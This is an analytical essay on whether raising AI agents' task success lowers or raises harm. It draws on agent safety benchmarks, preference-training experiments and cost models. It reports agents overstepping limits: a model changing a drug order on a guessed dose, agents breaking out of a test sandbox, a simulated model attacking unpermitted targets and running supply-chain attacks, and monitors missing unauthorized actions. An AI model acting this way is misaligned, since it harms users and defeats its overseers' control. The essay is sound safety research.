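Comparisons between models can't show what happens when a developer changes one of them, because a larger model may have had better safety training as well as more ability. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, tested such changes directly by training the same models for safety, helpfulness, or both.

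The experiment used the 144 simulated tasks in ToolEmu, with separate grades from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. Plaut removed references to safety from the instructions for grading helpfulness, so that a reckless agent could get full marks for finishing the job. In one task, a user asks for an increase in a patient's dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't specify the new dose. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the order, which earned 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose instead and earned 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

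Plaut collected 3,888 runs by 27 model versions and used them to train four small open-weight models with direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better run in each pair. Plaut used half of the tasks for training and the other half for testing, and always tested with a different grader from the one used for the training data.

None of the original models scored well on safety, so Plaut first trained them for it and then for helpfulness. The share of the safety gain that survived is

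persistence = (*S*<sub>both</sub> − *S*<sub>helpful</sub>) ÷ (*S*<sub>safe</sub> − *S*<sub>helpful</sub>),

where *S* is the safety score after both stages, after helpfulness training alone, or after safety training alone. If safety training alone gave a score of 2.5 and helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, a model that scored 2.34 after both would have kept 84% of the gain.

Models kept an average of 84% of their safety gain after later helpfulness training, at both training strengths that Plaut tested. The figure ranged from 64% to 105% across models and strengths. Plaut had expected helpfulness training to undo most of the safety gain, as earlier studies of chatbots had found. When safety training came second, only 11% of the helpfulness gain remained at one strength and 4% at the other.

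This is encouraging for adding success-raising training to an already safe agent, although the helpfulness stage still lowered safety somewhat. Across all the training combinations, larger gains in one score went with larger losses in the other, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation (*R*² = 0.77). Even training for both at once only moved the models along that line.

Before any of this training, the more helpful open-weight models also tended to be safer. Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.39 for helpfulness and 1.23 for safety, while Qwen 3 14B with reasoning switched on scored 2.73 and 1.80. But when Plaut retrained a single model, the two scores moved in opposite directions. A company deciding whether to retrain its agent should give more weight to the retraining result.

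The trade-off is avoidable. GPT-5.1 scored well on both, and an agent can usually do well on both by gathering information before it acts. Plaut had fewer training examples for the combined goal, which may be why the models didn't learn this approach. The 84% could also be misleading if the helpfulness training was ineffective, which Plaut doubts but hasn't ruled out. The experiment covers one benchmark and models far weaker than the ones companies now use.

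### When failure prevents harm

An agent that can't log in to a website can't leak the documents stored there. In *OpenAgentSafety*, agents failed 35% to 49% of tasks before reaching the point where they could do harm, often because of trouble with web pages or passwords. Fixing those failures would give the agents more chances to do harm.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues detected unsafe behavior in two ways. A language model read each run and looked for unsafe attempts, while a program checked whether damage had actually occurred, such as a deleted file or leaked data. They reported both rates only for tasks in which the agent reached the risky step. Multiplying by the share of tasks that got that far gives the rates for all tasks:

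| Model | Completed properly | Unsafe, according to the language model | Damage found by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 36.2% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 40.4% | 34.3% | 34.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 33.9% | 30.6% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.1% | 29.6% | 29.6% |

Both newer models did better than their predecessors on proper completion, which includes refusing when that is the right response. The language model also rated both slightly safer. But the program found damage in many more of their runs, nearly twice as many for GPT-5 as for GPT-4o.

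One explanation for the increase is that the newer models carried out more of the unsafe actions they attempted. Getting further in the task explains only part of the rise, because Claude Sonnet 4 reached the risky step about as often as Sonnet 3.7. The language model used as a judge may also have misjudged more of the newer models' runs. It was not very accurate on a sample of GPT-4o runs, where it found 35.9% unsafe and human experts found 71.7%. Some of the tasks also involved malicious users, and all four models are now old.

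Even so, these results are evidence against the premise that success-raising measures leave competent wrongdoing unchanged. So are AISI's simulations, in which many of GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks ended only because the model could not create an account. The premise is more likely to hold for a measure with a narrow effect. Teaching the maintenance agent to read disk-usage reports correctly is unlikely to help it misuse a password, but making it better at overcoming obstacles in general could.

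### Spending the gain on more use

An improvement can also change how much risk people choose to take. A simple model compares how constraints and success-raising measures affect that choice. Suppose that completed maintenance tasks now differ in value, instead of all being worth $50, and that the company assigns every task worth more than it costs. Each attempt costs $30 in computing and staff time plus $50 in expected harm. At an 80% success rate, a completed task costs $80 ÷ 0.8 = $100.

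If a measure lowers that cost, tasks that were not worthwhile become so. Let the number of completed tasks grow from 800 to

800 × (old cost ÷ new cost)<sup>*e*</sup>,

where *e*, the elasticity, describes how strongly use responds to cost. The table shows expected harm a month after the company has adjusted, starting from $50,000.

| Measure | *e* = 1 | *e* = 2 | *e* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gate that misses 17% of destructive actions | $17,700 | $36,700 | $76,300 |
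| Success raised to 90%, with harm per attempt unchanged | $50,000 | $56,300 | $63,300 |
| Success raised to 90%, with harm per attempt halved | $36,400 | $59,500 | $97,400 |

The gate keeps most of its benefit if use responds weakly, but every measure in the table increases total harm if use responds strongly. The last row is the most troubling because the success-raising measure halves the danger of each attempt, yet total harm still rises at an elasticity of 2. This measure makes use more attractive by reducing both damage and failures, while the gate reduces only damage.

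The elasticities are invented, and the company may run out of useful tasks long before it reaches these totals. The model also assumes that the company pays for all the harm. If customers bear part of it, a safety improvement saves the company less and should encourage less growth, though the company would have started from a riskier level of use.

Competition can add to the effect. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses game theory to study when states deploy a technology such as AI before learning how to minimize its risks. When the rivals are only moderately adversarial, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The result does not extend to highly adversarial rivals.

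The model concerns states rather than companies with software agents, but it suggests that a technique that helps a lagging competitor catch up can bring in a user that had been holding back. Total risk may then rise even if the technique makes each existing user safer, and a single company's accounts would not show the increase.

The premise that the deployment response won't cancel the gain is therefore the least safe for a company to assume. Whether it's true can vary between markets even when the technique is the same. But a company can make it true for its own agent by limiting how many tasks the agent gets until the company has measured the harm.

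### Do only constraints reduce risk?

People who distrust measures that raise task success might claim that only constraints reduce risk. They could argue that constraints work whatever causes a dangerous action, that they still work when an agent is under pressure to finish, and that their drawbacks don't lead people to remove them.

Constraints work against many causes, but some have to detect the danger first, and auto mode missed 81% of the unauthorized actions in Ji and colleagues' test. A 48-hour delay on every deletion works without detecting which deletions are dangerous, but it doesn't help with leaked secrets.

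OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and reached Hugging Face, which shows that a boundary can fail under pressure. But the alternatives are usually weaker. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra attacked other targets in 4 of 49 runs despite a sentence defining the permitted ones, and it needed no technical flaw to disregard that sentence. Whether a boundary holds depends partly on the agent inside it, so a company that makes its agent better at getting around obstacles should test its sandbox again.

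The claim about the burden on users is the weakest of the three, since a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Supporters of constraints can answer that people have less reason to bypass a check that rarely interrupts them. This is a good argument for better constraints, but it also implies that people may bypass the ones that interrupt them often.

Even a constraint that stays in place leaves some harm, and the amount depends on how often the agent attempts something dangerous. Suppose the maintenance agent attempts ten destructive actions a month and its gate misses 17% of them, for an expected harm of $8,500 a month. If better planning cuts the attempts to five and the gate still misses 17%, expected harm falls to $4,250. In that case, the effects of the two kinds of measure multiply.

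Measures that raise task success don't always reduce risk. Planning might prevent only the obvious errors, which the gate would have caught anyway. The actions the gate misses would all remain, and expected harm would stay at $8,500. A company should therefore judge a success-raising measure by how much it reduces the harm that remains with the constraints in place.

Some measures neither constrain agents nor raise their success rate. Plaut's safety training changed what agents decided to do without blocking any action, though it usually made them somewhat less helpful. The added sentence in AISI's test worked similarly. Both measures reduced unsafe behavior, so the rival claim that only constraints reduce risk can't be true.

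### Is reliability a kind of safety?

Part of the dispute is about definitions. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as part of reliability, defining it narrowly as bounded harm when things go wrong. Leveson treats safety and reliability as separate. Ren and colleagues would regard a reliability score that closely follows general ability as a measure of capability.

Rabanser and colleagues discuss the objection that reliability is redundant because a capable enough model will also be reliable. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent, and could be perfectly calibrated by always being certain. But they consider this irrelevant in practice, since agents are far from perfect and researchers keep making harder tests. In *New Paper*, they estimate that agents working alone in high-stakes settings would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy before reliability stopped being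 a concern.

The maintenance agent would fail about one task a month at a 99.9% success rate, and about one every eight years at 99.999%. But if all ten destructive actions occurred in successful runs, even a 100% success rate would not prevent any of them.

For a company, whether a change is labeled safety or capability matters less than its measured effect on harm. The company could run the same tasks with and without a new planning step, then compare the number and cost of destructive actions. Ren and colleagues similarly argue that researchers should test whether a safety measure differs from capability instead of relying on verbal distinctions.

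That test takes many runs because destructive actions are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 80% to 90%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 200 runs of each version. By the same standard, detecting a fall in destructive runs from 1% to 0.5% takes about 4,700 runs of each. At 1,000 tasks a month, the company could finish the test of success within two weeks, but the test of destructive runs would take more than nine months.
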